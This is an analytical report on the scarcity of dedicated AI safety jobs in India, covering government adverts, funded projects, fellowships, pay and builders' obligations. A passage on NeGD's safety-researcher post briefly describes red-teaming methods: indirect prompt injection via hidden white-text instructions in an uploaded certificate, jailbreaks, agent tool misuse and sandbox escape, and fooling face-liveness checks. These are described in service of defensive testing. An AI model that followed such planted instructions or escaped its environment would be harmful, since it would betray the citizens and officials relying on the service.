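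The two assistant managers would work less directly with the models. IndiaAI (2026) wanted the first to assess project proposals, follow the chosen projects and report on their progress. Applicants needed two years' experience in technology policy and two in project management or similar work. Advanced knowledge of Microsoft Office was preferred, and no experience of machine learning was requested. That is reasonable for somebody who tracks budgets and deadlines, but this person would need help to judge whether a project's results were any good.

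IndiaAI's *Assistant Manager, Safe & Trusted AI Pillar* would mostly support the general manager by arranging meetings, taking minutes, keeping records and chasing partners about deadlines. When the pillar tests a model, the assistant manager would coordinate data collection and pass messages between the technical teams and the outside evaluators. So IndiaAI expected technical teams to exist, but none of the four adverts was for a member of one.

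IndiaAI was still looking for these managers 20 months after the minister announced the institute and seven months after Sarvam's two large models became public. There are good reasons to hire managers first, since somebody has to write contracts, pay grants and choose what to test before researchers can do much, and a director may want to pick the technical staff.

The terms of employment may make recruitment harder. In its January advert, IndiaAI calls the posts "purely temporary" and reserves the right to fill none of them and to dismiss staff with a month's notice. If it offers testers the same terms, they will have little protection when they report that a government-funded model is unsafe.

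### The post for a hands-on tester

NeGD's *AI Safety Researcher* advert is the only one of the five for a person who would attack and measure AI systems directly. Nearly all of the job's 18 listed duties concern finding or reducing faults in AI systems, so it clearly meets the definition of a dedicated safety role.

Part of the work is on models that sort or score things, such as systems that read documents, match faces or estimate whether a claim is fraudulent. The researcher would try to fool these models with altered inputs. For example, a face-recognition service may have a liveness check, meant to tell a real person from a photograph, and the researcher would look for photographs that pass it. The researcher would also try to work out from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in its training data. This is called membership inference, and it could expose a person's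 illness if the training data came from a hospital.

The researcher would also red-team language models. Besides ordinary jailbreaks, NeGD lists indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. For example, a citizen might upload a certificate to a government service with an instruction to approve the application hidden in white text on a white background. The researcher would check whether the assistant follows it. For agents, which can use software tools as well as write text, the tests cover tool misuse and escape from the restricted environment in which the agent runs.

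The researcher would also audit models for bias, using measures that can conflict. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of people in each group:

P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B).

Equalised odds requires it to be equally accurate for each group, so that it catches the same share of real frauds and wrongly flags the same share of honest people. Take a fraud-scoring model and two districts with 1,000 claims each. In the first district 50 claims are fraudulent, and in the second 20 are. The model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the honest claims in both. It flags

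- first district: 0.80 × 50 + 0.02 × 950 = 59 claims
- second district: 0.80 × 20 + 0.02 × 980 ≈ 36 claims

The model satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity. Software can't determine which measure matters for the scheme, so a person has to decide.

All of this is safety work, but NeGD wants it done on government applications. The division's services include DigiLocker, which stores people's official documents, and UMANG, an app for government services. The researcher would test what NeGD calls "pod deliverables", the systems that its development teams build. The researcher should catch an assistant that shows one citizen another's documents, for example. Testing whether Sarvam 105B gives instructions for poisoning someone is outside the job, unless a government service runs on that model.

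Even then, the researcher could recommend an output filter or tighter limits on what the assistant may do, which would protect that service's users. But only Sarvam could retrain the model to protect everyone else who uses it.

Builders might still benefit, because NeGD wants the researcher to publish test sets and red-teaming guides on AIKosh. Hindi prompts that make a government chatbot fail would help Sarvam or BharatGen. But this is one post for a programme with several development teams, and the advert doesn't show whether NeGD has filled it.

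### The thirteen funded projects

The Mission also pays other organisations to work on safety. MeitY listed the first eight projects in its December 2024 answer. Tech Observer's *IndiaAI selects five AI projects for deepfake detection* lists the five from the second round, which the government announced in October 2025.

| Round | Subject | Host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine unlearning in generative foundation models | IIT Jodhpur |
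| 1 | Synthetic data to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee |
| 1 | Bias in healthcare systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| 1 | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology |
| 1 | Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| 1 | Tools for assessing fairness | IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Center |
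| 1 | ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms | Civic Data Labs |
| 1 | Track-LLM, risk assessment for language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| 2 | Saakshya, deepfake detection | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras |
| 2 | AI Vishleshak, detection of deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh |
| 2 | Real-time detection of fake voices | IIT Kharagpur |
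| 2 | Gender bias in language models for farming | Digital Futures Lab and Karya |
| 2 | Anvil, penetration testing for generative AI | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad |

None of the project titles names a sovereign model. Titles are short, so a team may still be testing one, and this is plausible for four of the projects. Track-LLM and Anvil both concern the risks of language models in general. Press Information Bureau (2025) describes Anvil as a "Penetration Testing & Evaluation Tool", and such a tool could test Sarvam 105B as easily as a foreign model. IIT Jodhpur's unlearning methods might remove harmful material from any of the builders' models. The farming project fits best, because BharatGen has released AgriParam, a model for farming.

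Researchers at two of the hosts, Amrita and IIT Jodhpur, have tested Sarvam's models, but it isn't clear whether the Mission's grants paid for any of that work.

Three of the five projects in the second round are on deepfakes, a serious problem in India. A good detector would protect people from fraud, but it examines recordings that already exist, whichever model produced them. It doesn't show a builder how its own model behaves or make that model safer, so a full-time researcher on one of these projects would not hold a dedicated safety role as defined here. IIT Madras and IIT Mandi, which host two of the three, are also helping to build a sovereign model as partners in BharatGen, but their Mission-funded safety projects aren't about that model.

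Most of the other projects are on bias, fairness or privacy. None of the 13 titles mentions refusals, alignment or dangerous capabilities.

Over 400 organisations or teams submitted proposals in the second round, so only about 1% succeeded. This suggests that India has more people willing to do this work than the pillar funds, although many of the proposals may have been weak. IndiaAI had also invited proposals on watermarking, ethical frameworks and risk assessment, but none of the five winners is listed under those themes.

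Neither MeitY's list nor Tech Observer's gives the size of any grant. If the projects split half of the pillar's budget equally, each would get about ₹79 lakh, or roughly $83,000. That could pay for one or two researchers for a couple of years.

The total reached 13 in October 2025 and was still 13 when Shrivastava spoke a year later. He linked the next increase to the institute's formal establishment, so the delay in setting it up may also be holding back grants to researchers elsewhere.

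### What the government requires of builders

The Mission could create safety jobs at the builders by making safety work a condition of its support. Its published selection criteria don't include this condition, and it isn't clear whether the ministry's agreements with individual builders do.

One of the director's duties was to "integrate safety and trust considerations" into the IndiaAI Mission's other work, including computing and models. This hints that the link between funding and safety was weak in May 2026, although the wording would also fit a director who was to improve existing conditions.

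The ministry could easily add a condition to its grants, because it already ties them to milestones. It could hold back the last payment until a builder had published its model's refusal rates in, say, ten Indian languages. The builder would then have to assign somebody to the work, although it could hire a contractor instead of creating a post.

The government's general AI policy has so far relied on voluntary measures. A committee that the ministry set up in July 2025 wrote the India AI Governance Guidelines, which were published that November. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) summarises their seven principles. The third is "Innovation over Restraint", under which, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".

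The committee lists bias, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems among the risks, and it recommends a national system for reporting AI incidents. It also wants compulsory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors, which would apply mainly to organisations that use AI, such as power companies and hospitals, and less to the companies that train the models. To reduce risk more broadly, the committee favours voluntary frameworks, which the government would encourage through standards, audits and incentives, although the summary notes that existing voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". The summary contains no requirement for builders to test their models or employ safety staff.

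The guidelines also partly answer O'Brien's question of 2024. Under the committee's plan, the institute would have an advisory role, doing research, drafting standards, developing tests and benchmarks, and giving technical guidance to regulators and industry. The committee asked the government to give it "adequate resources", but the summary gives no figure.

The government acted faster on the committee's other proposals. On 13 April 2026 it set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, which coordinates policy between ministries, and it also created an expert committee to advise the group. According to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Vaishnaw chairs the group, which consists largely of senior officials, while the expert committee includes industry associations and two academics, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras and Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar. Nearly all these people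 already had full-time jobs, which helps explain why the ministry could set up both bodies before it had advertised for the institute's director. Neither body adds a dedicated safety role, although the group's mandate includes sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and someone will have to supply evidence for those decisions.

Earlier in 2026 the government said that it didn't need a general AI law at that stage, but in October it began to talk about binding rules. Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days, which would form the basis of regulations (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He called safety "the most important point" of the paper and said that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with AI's risks (Prokerala, 2026, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next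 month*). Two weeks later he said that the risks now justified a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*).

If industry has the main responsibility, builders may have to do more safety work themselves, and how much more depends on their specific duties. Writing and publishing a safety policy would take a lawyer a few days. Testing every new model in several languages and reporting the results would require at least one full-time post at a builder like Sarvam.

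Government contracts could have a similar effect sooner. Aryan reports that the government also plans to approve a list of startups and companies that can bid for AI projects in central and state departments. NeGD's safety researcher would help write safety requirements into the division's procurement documents and review bidders' proposals for security. A builder that wanted such contracts would then have a commercial reason to employ someone who could meet the requirements.

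The consultation paper was due in early November. On 6 December the ministry still hadn't released it and cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The delay may lead to stricter proposals, since recent advances have raised concern worldwide about AI and encryption. For now, no published rule requires a builder to employ anyone to make its models safe.

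## Where Indian safety researchers work instead

Nobody seems to publish a count of Indian safety researchers or a list of their employers, but staff pages, job adverts and fellowship records give a partial picture. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras employs a few researchers in India, and some smaller organisations do some safety work among other projects. Most paid routes into the field lead abroad, usually to Berkeley or London.

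National statistics on AI talent are too broad to help much in locating safety researchers. *The Country That Trains the World's AI Engineers* (Kankar, 2026) reports that India has the world's second-largest pool of AI researchers, after the United States. Another 2.36 million people work in India's global capability centres, the offices that foreign companies run there for engineering and other work. Kankar also cites Stanford University's AI Index 2026 in arguing that India keeps losing its best AI builders. These figures count AI workers in general, and the capability centres probably employ many people who do no AI work. The numbers would not change noticeably if a few hundred safety researchers left India or returned.

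### Foreign laboratories' Indian offices

An Indian safety researcher could in principle work for a foreign laboratory without leaving India. Anthropic, which has large safety teams in the United States, has opened an office in Bengaluru and plans to hire local people "across a wide array of roles".

The jobs Anthropic has advertised in Bengaluru are mostly commercial. The *Account Executive, Public Sector (India)* (2026) would sell to the Indian government, and the *Solutions Architect, Applied AI* (2026) would be an engineer who advises large companies before they buy. The person hired for *Startup Partnerships* would get startups to build on Claude, Anthropic's model. The *India Communication Lead* was to be the company's first communications hire in India. Anthropic also wanted someone to win contracts with big Indian companies.

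The remaining advert, *Applied AI Engineer, Beneficial Deployments*, is for an engineer who helps nonprofits and foundations use Claude. The job is to expand the model's use, which might do a lot of good, for instance by helping a charity answer farmers' questions. Staff in another office would look for harm the model might do.

None of the six adverts is for a dedicated safety role. That is fair evidence that Anthropic wasn't building a safety team in Bengaluru when it posted them, though it may have advertised other jobs. New offices often begin with sales, so it may hire researchers there later. Its terms wouldn't prevent this, since for one Bengaluru post Anthropic asks staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office, and it sponsors visas.

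Job boards can overstate the number of safety jobs in India. Inference Jobs' *AI Safety Jobs in Bengaluru, Karnataka, India* lists 40 posts, which would outnumber all other safety vacancies in the country combined if they were all safety jobs. But the visible listings include a technical recruiter and a sales engineer at ElevenLabs, a voice company, both open to applicants anywhere in the world. Another is a partnerships job at the Canadian company Cohere, mainly for someone in South Korea. The board seems to apply the "AI safety" label to any job at an AI company.

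OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research have no comparable set of job adverts, so it's unclear whether any of them employs safety staff in India. Microsoft Research is perhaps the most likely to. It has had a laboratory in Bengaluru since 2005, and some of its researchers there study how well language models handle Indian languages. Part of that work would count as safety work, but it's unknown whether safety is anyone's main job.

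### The Centre for Responsible AI

The clearest safety jobs in India outside government are at the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), which IIT Madras opened in 2023. Balaraman Ravindran, one of the two academics on the government's expert committee on AI, heads the centre. Gokul Krishnan was its first employee, according to his website. *Research Scientist @ Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) Launched at IIT Madras* (Krishnan, 2023) describes the centre's subject as "Responsible AI, AI safety and related avenues", with an extra focus on India. Krishnan has since become a senior research scientist there, according to his *Interviews & Features*.

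Few people had done so by April 2024, when CeRAI listed its staff by role. The list had four clear research posts: one research scientist, one postdoctoral researcher and two post-baccalaureate fellows, who are recent graduates. It also had professors, advisers, managers, a doctoral student and a project associate, but the professors also teach and the managers don't study models. The list is more than two and a half years old, and the centre has probably grown since.

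In November 2026 CeRAI listed posts for research scientists, senior research scientists, post-baccalaureate fellows and a senior policy analyst. It also had "immediate requirements" for project staff, including an AI engineer and several kinds of research assistant. It did not give the number of vacancies or the pay.

Only some of these posts would count as dedicated safety roles. A research scientist who measures caste bias in language models full-time would qualify. The policy analyst would write briefs and draft legislation, which may influence how companies build models but doesn't involve working on one. Two of the research assistants would work on learning science, which is probably about education. Whether the engineer qualifies depends on the project. Even if just half of the listed posts qualify, CeRAI has advertised more safety jobs than Sarvam.

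Google gave CeRAI $1 million at its launch (Ranganath, 2023, *IIT Madras establishes center for responsible AI; Google contributes USD 1 million*). That was about ₹8 crore at the exchange rate of the time, or 40% of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar's five-year budget. In April 2024 a director of Google Research India also sat on a committee that oversaw the centre. It is awkward for one of India's few safety employers to have taken so much money from a company whose models it might want to test, though this doesn't show that CeRAI is lenient towards Google.

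The centre's list of associates shows how small the field is. In 2024 it included the founder of Digital Futures Lab and a co-founder of Tattle Civic Technologies. Digital Futures Lab, a non-profit research group, also runs one of the government's safety projects with Karya, a data company. *Field Notes from India #1*, a 2026 post by an organiser in India's effective altruism community, describes that community as "a village". The community treats AI safety as one of its main causes.

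### Karya, testing firms and policy groups

Karya pays people to check models, but many of its workers are freelancers. It recruits them through charities, self-help groups and district officers, mostly to record speech in their own dialects. It also collects common questions and checks whether a model's answers are useful to the people who ask them. Its co-founder Manu Chopra told Shaastra that a model recommending Tylenol, an American painkiller brand, is not much help to a farmer in rural India.

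Karya has also looked for gender bias. It first held workshops to find out what bias meant to the people it was working with. It asked them to complete sentences from their own experience, such as "When my husband said ___, I didn't like it." A tester in a Bengaluru office would have trouble inventing the answers and might not recognise them as harmful if a model produced them.

Freelancers like these could be the native readers a builder would need to test a model in 22 languages. But someone paid to grade 200 answers in Santali does safety work without holding a safety post. The people at Karya and Digital Futures Lab who design the tests and train the readers may well hold such posts, but the number of safety staff at each organisation is not known.

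Among companies that sell AI tools, AryaXAI comes nearest to advertising an alignment job. In 2026 it was advertising for an *AI Research Scientist* on an Indian job board, and the ad said the company builds "explainable, safe, and aligned systems". The safety language is mostly about the company, though, and the job itself is to work on "very large-scale industry problems". The post would count as an alignment job if the researcher tries to work out why a bank's model turns down certain applicants, so that the bank can stop it from rejecting people unfairly, but not if she mainly makes the explanations quicker to compute.

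Policy and field-building jobs offer another way to stay in India. Carnegie India runs a one-year, full-time programme in New Delhi for recent graduates, who may work on semiconductors or space as well as AI. Aditya Arpitha Prasad coordinates alignment field-building in India, helping other people get into the subject. These jobs don't involve working on models, so they aren't safety research posts, though they may lead to one.

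### The fellowships

Many people enter safety research through a fellowship, which offers a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. MATS, one of the biggest, runs in Berkeley and London with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller organisations. MATS says about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120, or one in 18, got offers. Competition has become much tougher. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that only 878 people applied three cohorts earlier.

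That analysis breaks applicants down by education but not by country, so it doesn't show how many Indian safety researchers MATS has produced.

MATS's figures on later careers cover all its fellows, not just Indians. In early 2026 it counted 446 fellows over four years and reported that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. A newer MATS figure, for people who took part before 2026, is 75%. In the programme's alumni survey, about 95% of 106 respondents were at safety organisations and about 81% were at frontier laboratories, so the two categories must overlap heavily. People with good jobs are also more likely to answer such a survey, which makes 75% the safer figure. If Indian fellows do as well as the rest, about three in four stay in the field, and most of them probably work abroad because their mentors' employers are there.

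Joining MATS in America is harder from India than from most rich countries. MATS helps fellows get a J-1, an American visa for exchange visitors. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* also mentions the B-1 business visa, which allows a stay of up to 180 days but can take a long time to get. Citizens of countries in the American visa waiver scheme can get approval online in three days, but India isn't in the scheme. MATS can move a fellow to its London office if the visa doesn't arrive in time. It will also consider remote work for exceptional candidates.

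Anthropic's own safety fellowship is stricter. Signpost News reports that applicants need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. This favours Indians who have already moved abroad, because an engineer in Hyderabad normally has no such permission, while one who took a master's degree in Toronto may well have it.

OpenAI's fellowship might suit a researcher who wants to stay in India. It runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and fellows can work remotely or from desks in Berkeley. They get a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. They don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so working from Pune would be less of a disadvantage for a fellow than for an employee. It isn't clear how many fellows OpenAI took or whether any live in India.

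In June 2024 Axiom Futures, an Indian group that grew out of the training organisation Impact Academy, started a two-month, full-time alignment fellowship in Bengaluru. Fellows got a stipend, housing, an office and a week in London, and worked with mentors from safety organisations. The group also taught an online course that summer, mainly for Indians in India and abroad, which it announced in *Launching Applications for AI Safety Careers Course India*.

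By the end of that year Impact Academy was recruiting for a fellowship that placed people from all over the world. Its *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!* names four of the hosts, none of them Indian: the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, the safety research groups FAR.AI and Conjecture, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Fellows would work at the host's offices for three to six months if they could get a visa, and those who did well could expect a chance to stay on full-time. A successful Indian fellow would probably end up with a job abroad. Impact Academy doesn't seem to have published how many Indians took part in either fellowship or what they did afterwards.

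Introductory courses are also available, such as AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI* from 2025, but Indian students who finish one still need someone to fund their research.

### Pay, computing and the freedom to publish

CeRAI doesn't publish its salaries, so the best guide is a fellowship at the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI (RBCDSAI), in the same institute. RBCDSAI hires researchers with recent doctorates to work on AI for social good. CeRAI recruits from the same group of people, though these aren't safety posts. The table compares the RBCDSAI fellowship with a MATS fellowship and an engineering job at Sarvam, converting dollars at about ₹95.

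| | RBCDSAI fellow | MATS fellow, summer 2027 | Engineer at Sarvam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ₹15–18 lakh a year | $19,200 (₹18.2 lakh) for 12 weeks | No figure found |
| Housing and food | No mention | Free | No figure found |
| Length | Three years, not renewable | 12 weeks, often with an extension | Ordinary employment |
| Computing | Institute's machines, plus a research grant of up to ₹30 lakh | $24,000 (₹22.8 lakh) | Company has had about 4,000 GPUs |
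| Publishing | Independent research | Over 215 publications by fellows so far | Company decides what to release |
| Visa for an Indian | None | J-1 | None |

A MATS fellow gets slightly more for 12 weeks than the best-paid fellow at IIT Madras gets for a year. The Indian figures may be out of date, since the centre converts ₹15 lakh to $20,000, an exchange rate from several years ago. Even if pay there has risen by half since then, MATS would still pay roughly three times as much per month. Prices are much lower in Chennai than in Berkeley, which would normally offset a good part of the difference, but MATS covers housing and food, so a fellow can save most of the stipend.

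IIT Madras says its fellows earn about as much as a new assistant professor at any IIT, so a professorship wouldn't close the pay gap. The Wadhwani School, CeRAI's parent, offers new professors an extra ₹3 lakh a year for three years, according to WSAI's *Prospective Faculty*, but each year's supplement equals only about two weeks of the MATS stipend.

The Indian job lasts three years and the MATS fellowship in California lasts 12 weeks, so a person with children might reasonably prefer Chennai, even at a quarter of the monthly pay. But over 80% of MATS fellows get an extension of six to 12 months, at $7,680 a month, which makes going less risky than the 12-week term suggests.

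MATS is a training programme, and a permanent research job at a big American laboratory probably pays several times as much. In India, the more tempting alternative may be Sarvam, where an engineer can work on large models in Bengaluru without a visa. No pay figure turned up for such a job, but engineers there would probably have to take a pay cut to do safety research at IIT Madras, because a company that has just raised $309 million can usually pay more than a public university.

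Access to computing power is a weaker reason to leave. At the IndiaAI Mission's lowest subsidised rate, a ₹30 lakh grant would pay for nearly 43,000 GPU hours, enough to run 40 GPUs for six weeks. The cheapest chips are not the fastest, but that matters little for testing. Running the 2,400 prompts from Garg's study on an open Indian model would use a tiny fraction of those hours. Researchers who want to study how the largest models behave in training have a better reason to leave, since only a few companies train such models and Indian universities can't buy access to that training.

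Researchers in India also depend on foreign companies for access to the best models. In June 2026 the American government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, according to Shaastra, which doesn't report how long the block lasted. The block would have stopped an Indian team testing one of those models, but not a team studying Sarvam's open models, which anyone can download and keep.

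Academics in India are probably about as free to publish as fellows abroad. Ranganath reports that CeRAI set out to produce journal and conference papers, software and datasets. OpenAI expects each of its fellows to finish with substantial research, such as a paper or a benchmark. An engineer at a model developer has less freedom, since the employer decides which results to publish. Sarvam's long reports on its models contain no safety scores, so if any staff there measured refusals, they either didn't get to publish the results or didn't try to.

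### Moves between builders and safety jobs

The one documented move between builders and safety organisations was from a builder into safety work. If the two regularly hired each other's people, a builder could gain safety expertise without training anyone.

ERA Fellowship, a safety research programme in Cambridge, England, lists a research engineer from Sarvam in *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. The engineer's entry describes them as one of 15 people who did the building. Sarvam's co-founder gave the same figure for the core model group, so the engineer was probably part of it.

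The fellowship lasts only a summer, and the engineer may have returned to Sarvam afterwards, which would give the company someone who knows its models first-hand and has spent some months on safety research. Otherwise, Sarvam has lost one of the people best able to do safety work on its models. Either way, at least one of its engineers wanted to do this work enough to apply for it abroad.

The safety field has also hired people from the universities behind the sovereign models. Axiom Futures' staff page lists an engineer who graduated in computer science from IIT Bombay in 2022 and went on to do alignment research at FAR.AI. He graduated before BharatGen began, so he can't have left it for alignment, but he had the training it needs and went into alignment soon after his degree.

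No record turned up of anyone moving in the other direction, from a safety job to one of India's builders. The same is true of Krutrim's former linguists taking jobs in safety testing, though they would be well suited to reading answers in Bengali or Malayalam. People change jobs without announcing it, and most of the builders publish no staff lists, so the lack of records is weak evidence of how often such moves happen.

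### Too few posts or too few candidates?

Indian researchers may go abroad because nobody in India is offering them a job. Or builders may want to hire safety researchers but not create the posts because so few good candidates stay. The lack of jobs and the lack of candidates can also reinforce each other.

AI safety posts appear to be scarce in India. The organisers of a conference for India's effective altruists asked 60 people what they needed. EAGx India's *Inside EA India* reports that 30 of the 55 who answered the relevant question named a lack of suitable jobs, fellowships or internships in India as a major barrier. The survey also covered work in global health and other causes, but AI safety and governance was the subject that most people wanted on the programme. When the community held an online event on AI safety in February 2026, 130 people registered and 70 came.

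That survey is small, and people who can't find a job have a reason to say there are none. The competition for the Mission's safety grants is better evidence. The government chose only five of the 400-odd applicants in the second round, so if even one in 20 was good, it turned away at least 15 good teams.

Worldwide fellowship numbers also make it hard to believe that India has nobody to hire. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete safety fellowships in 2026. If only 2% of them are Indian, that is 40 to 50 people, many times the number of hands-on safety posts found in the government's and Sarvam's adverts from the same year.

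There is also evidence of a shortage, mainly of people who are ready to lead. According to the same essay, many fellowships don't fill all their places, although some accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A programme can have thousands of applicants and still struggle to find enough suitable ones. Impact Academy was offering $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, which suggests it was short of good candidates. At today's exchange rate, that is more than a month's pay for the research fellows at IIT Madras. In the first round of a mentoring scheme for effective altruists in India, 15 people applied and only five got a mentor.

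The IndiaAI Safety Institute's long search for a director also fits this explanation, though governments can take months to fill a post even when they have excellent applicants.

The lack of posts looks like the bigger cause for junior researchers. There are some in India who apply for opportunities, and Sarvam already employed at least one. For senior posts, the shortage of candidates may matter just as much. Running a safety team at BharatGen takes several years of experience that almost nobody can get in India, and anyone who gets it abroad has to take a large pay cut to come home.

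Hiring records would help distinguish the two explanations. If there are too few posts, a newly advertised post should attract many qualified applicants, including some Indians living abroad, and be filled quickly. If there are too few candidates, adverts should stay open for months, and employers should begin raising the pay or lowering the requirements. CeRAI's "immediate requirements" could fit either pattern, because a fast-growing centre also needs people immediately.

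The government already holds some of this information. NeGD knows how many people applied to be its AI safety researcher by 23 August 2026 and how many of them had ever tested a model. An Indian citizen could ask for those numbers under the Right to Information Act, though the agency might refuse. MATS could publish how many of its applicants and fellows come from India, and where the Indian alumni live now.

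The most direct way to test whether qualified candidates are scarce would be for a builder to advertise a job. Sarvam, for example, could advertise one full-time post working on model refusals in Indian languages, at the same pay as its model engineers, and keep the advert open for two months. If 30 people with relevant research applied, a lack of candidates could no longer explain why the company has no such specialist. If only two applied and both turned the job down for offers in London, Sarvam could reasonably blame a shortage of candidates, and the government would have a reason to spend its safety money on training and keeping researchers before asking builders to hire them.

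## Whether builders behind the frontier need safety staff

India's builders may have so few safety posts because they don't need them. Some officials and businesspeople say India's models are far from the most powerful, so the country should concentrate on useful applications and leave the dangers of advanced AI to the companies creating it. This is a good argument against hiring alignment researchers today, but a poor one against hiring content-safety staff, because even a weak model can give a farmer dangerous advice. The argument also became harder to apply in November 2026, when Sarvam began selling access to foreign models.

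### The case for waiting

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, but its parts are common in Indian debate:

1. Indian models are well below the frontier.
2. Catastrophic risks come from frontier systems.
3. Money and skilled people are scarce.
4. So builders should spend them on better models and applications, not on dedicated safety staff.

The IT ministry has endorsed much of this. In September 2026, when researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning publicly about their own models, a reporter asked ministry officials whether India would slow down. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) quotes unnamed officials as replying, "We are not at the frontier end of it," so they saw no reason to pause. They said India had always aimed for applications and models that work for its people, not necessarily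 frontier models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) also think India should worry more for now about wider use of AI and its consequences.

But the officials were rejecting a pause, not safety staff. They also said they were concerned about safety and were tightening incident-reporting rules. A builder could agree with them and still hire a red-teamer, which would hardly slow its research.

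Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, calls India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer" in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). He proposes keeping safety rules voluntary for companies that train models and making them binding on organisations that use AI in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale or if a deployed system caused systemic harm in India.

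There are good reasons to start with deployment. A bank knows what its loan assistant is for and can check it against lending law, while Sarvam can't foresee every use of its models. A rule on deployment would also cover a bank that uses an American model.

The weakness is in the two conditions for reconsidering. One is met only after serious harm has occurred. The other depends on the position of the frontier, which keeps moving, so a laboratory that always stayed two years behind would never meet it.

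### How well the premises hold up

The Indian models released so far are well below the frontier. In its documentation, Sarvam claims only that Sarvam-105B matches or outperforms most frontier models "of its class", and the model's scores are close to those of OpenAI's older GPT-OSS-120B.

The claim about catastrophic risk is mostly true today, but a model's rank doesn't determine what it can do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and in June the American government put export controls on two other Claude models. Lalitagauri Kulkarni describes both events in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026). If an Indian builder were two years behind, it would have a similar model in 2028. That model would be behind the frontier but could still do whatever had worried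 the Americans in 2026. Companies would have had two years to repair their software, which would reduce the danger without removing it. A model's abilities are therefore a better basis than its rank for deciding whether to hire safety staff, and somebody has to test those abilities.

Sarvam may need such tests fairly soon. Its planned trillion-parameter model is meant for uses including coding, cybersecurity and biomolecules, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Frontier companies test for catastrophic misuse in areas including cybersecurity and biology. Sarvam is aiming for ability in both, so it can't assume the model will have none. The model may still turn out to be mediocre at both, and its size alone won't make it dangerous.

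The claim that money is scarce is the weakest premise, at least for the large builders. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint of the Mission's computing subsidies up to October 2026. Builders of foundation models got ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore committed, or 83%, while researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%.

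If a safety specialist costs ₹30 lakh a year, the same money would run Sarvam's 4,000 or so GPUs for less than 11 hours at the Mission's cheapest rate. Even if a good specialist cost four times as much, the money would cover less than two days of computing. The expense would matter more to a startup with a handful of staff.

Skilled people are harder to replace than computing time. Sarvam's core model group has about 15 people, so moving one to safety would shrink it by nearly 7%. That loss is a good reason to recruit an extra person for safety instead.

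### The case for hiring now

The government wants Indian models in public services, where people often can't choose another provider. The most important example is Aadhaar, the identity system that covers more than a billion people. Sarvam has a partnership with the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, according to PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). Sarvam is to provide voice interaction, feedback during enrolment and real-time fraud alerts, in ten Indian languages. Its software will run on UIDAI's own secure computers.

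Small error rates matter a great deal at this scale. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fraud detector checks ten million transactions a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest transactions. That gives

- real frauds flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- honest transactions flagged: 0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000

About eleven in twelve alerts would flag honest people. If alerts delayed pensions, a detector that wrongly flags honest people 0.1% of the time would still hurt thousands of them a day. The harm would be worse if most of the errors fell on speakers of one language.

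PIB doesn't say who tests the Aadhaar system. UIDAI is in the best position to test it, because the system runs on its computers and it would receive the complaints. This supports Mangalwedhe's view that duties should start with the deployer. But if UIDAI found that the voice assistant misunderstood older Odia speakers, it would probably need Sarvam to retrain the model.

Relying on deployers alone also repeats a lot of work. The government's language platform, BHASHINI, offers Sarvam's open models to developers of citizen services, according to *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models*. If 50 departments built services on the same model and each ran a full multilingual safety test, which takes nine weeks of reading, they would spend 450 weeks on work Sarvam could do once. Each department would still have to test its own service, but it could start from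 Sarvam's results.

Foreign developers' tests won't fill the gap. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Business Standard that tests for India must account for language, regional accents, gender, caste, religion and socioeconomic differences. He works in AI testing, so he has an interest in saying this, but the evidence supports him, since Sarvam-1's bias appeared only when the questions were Indian. This supports the case for Indian tests but doesn't settle who should employ the testers.

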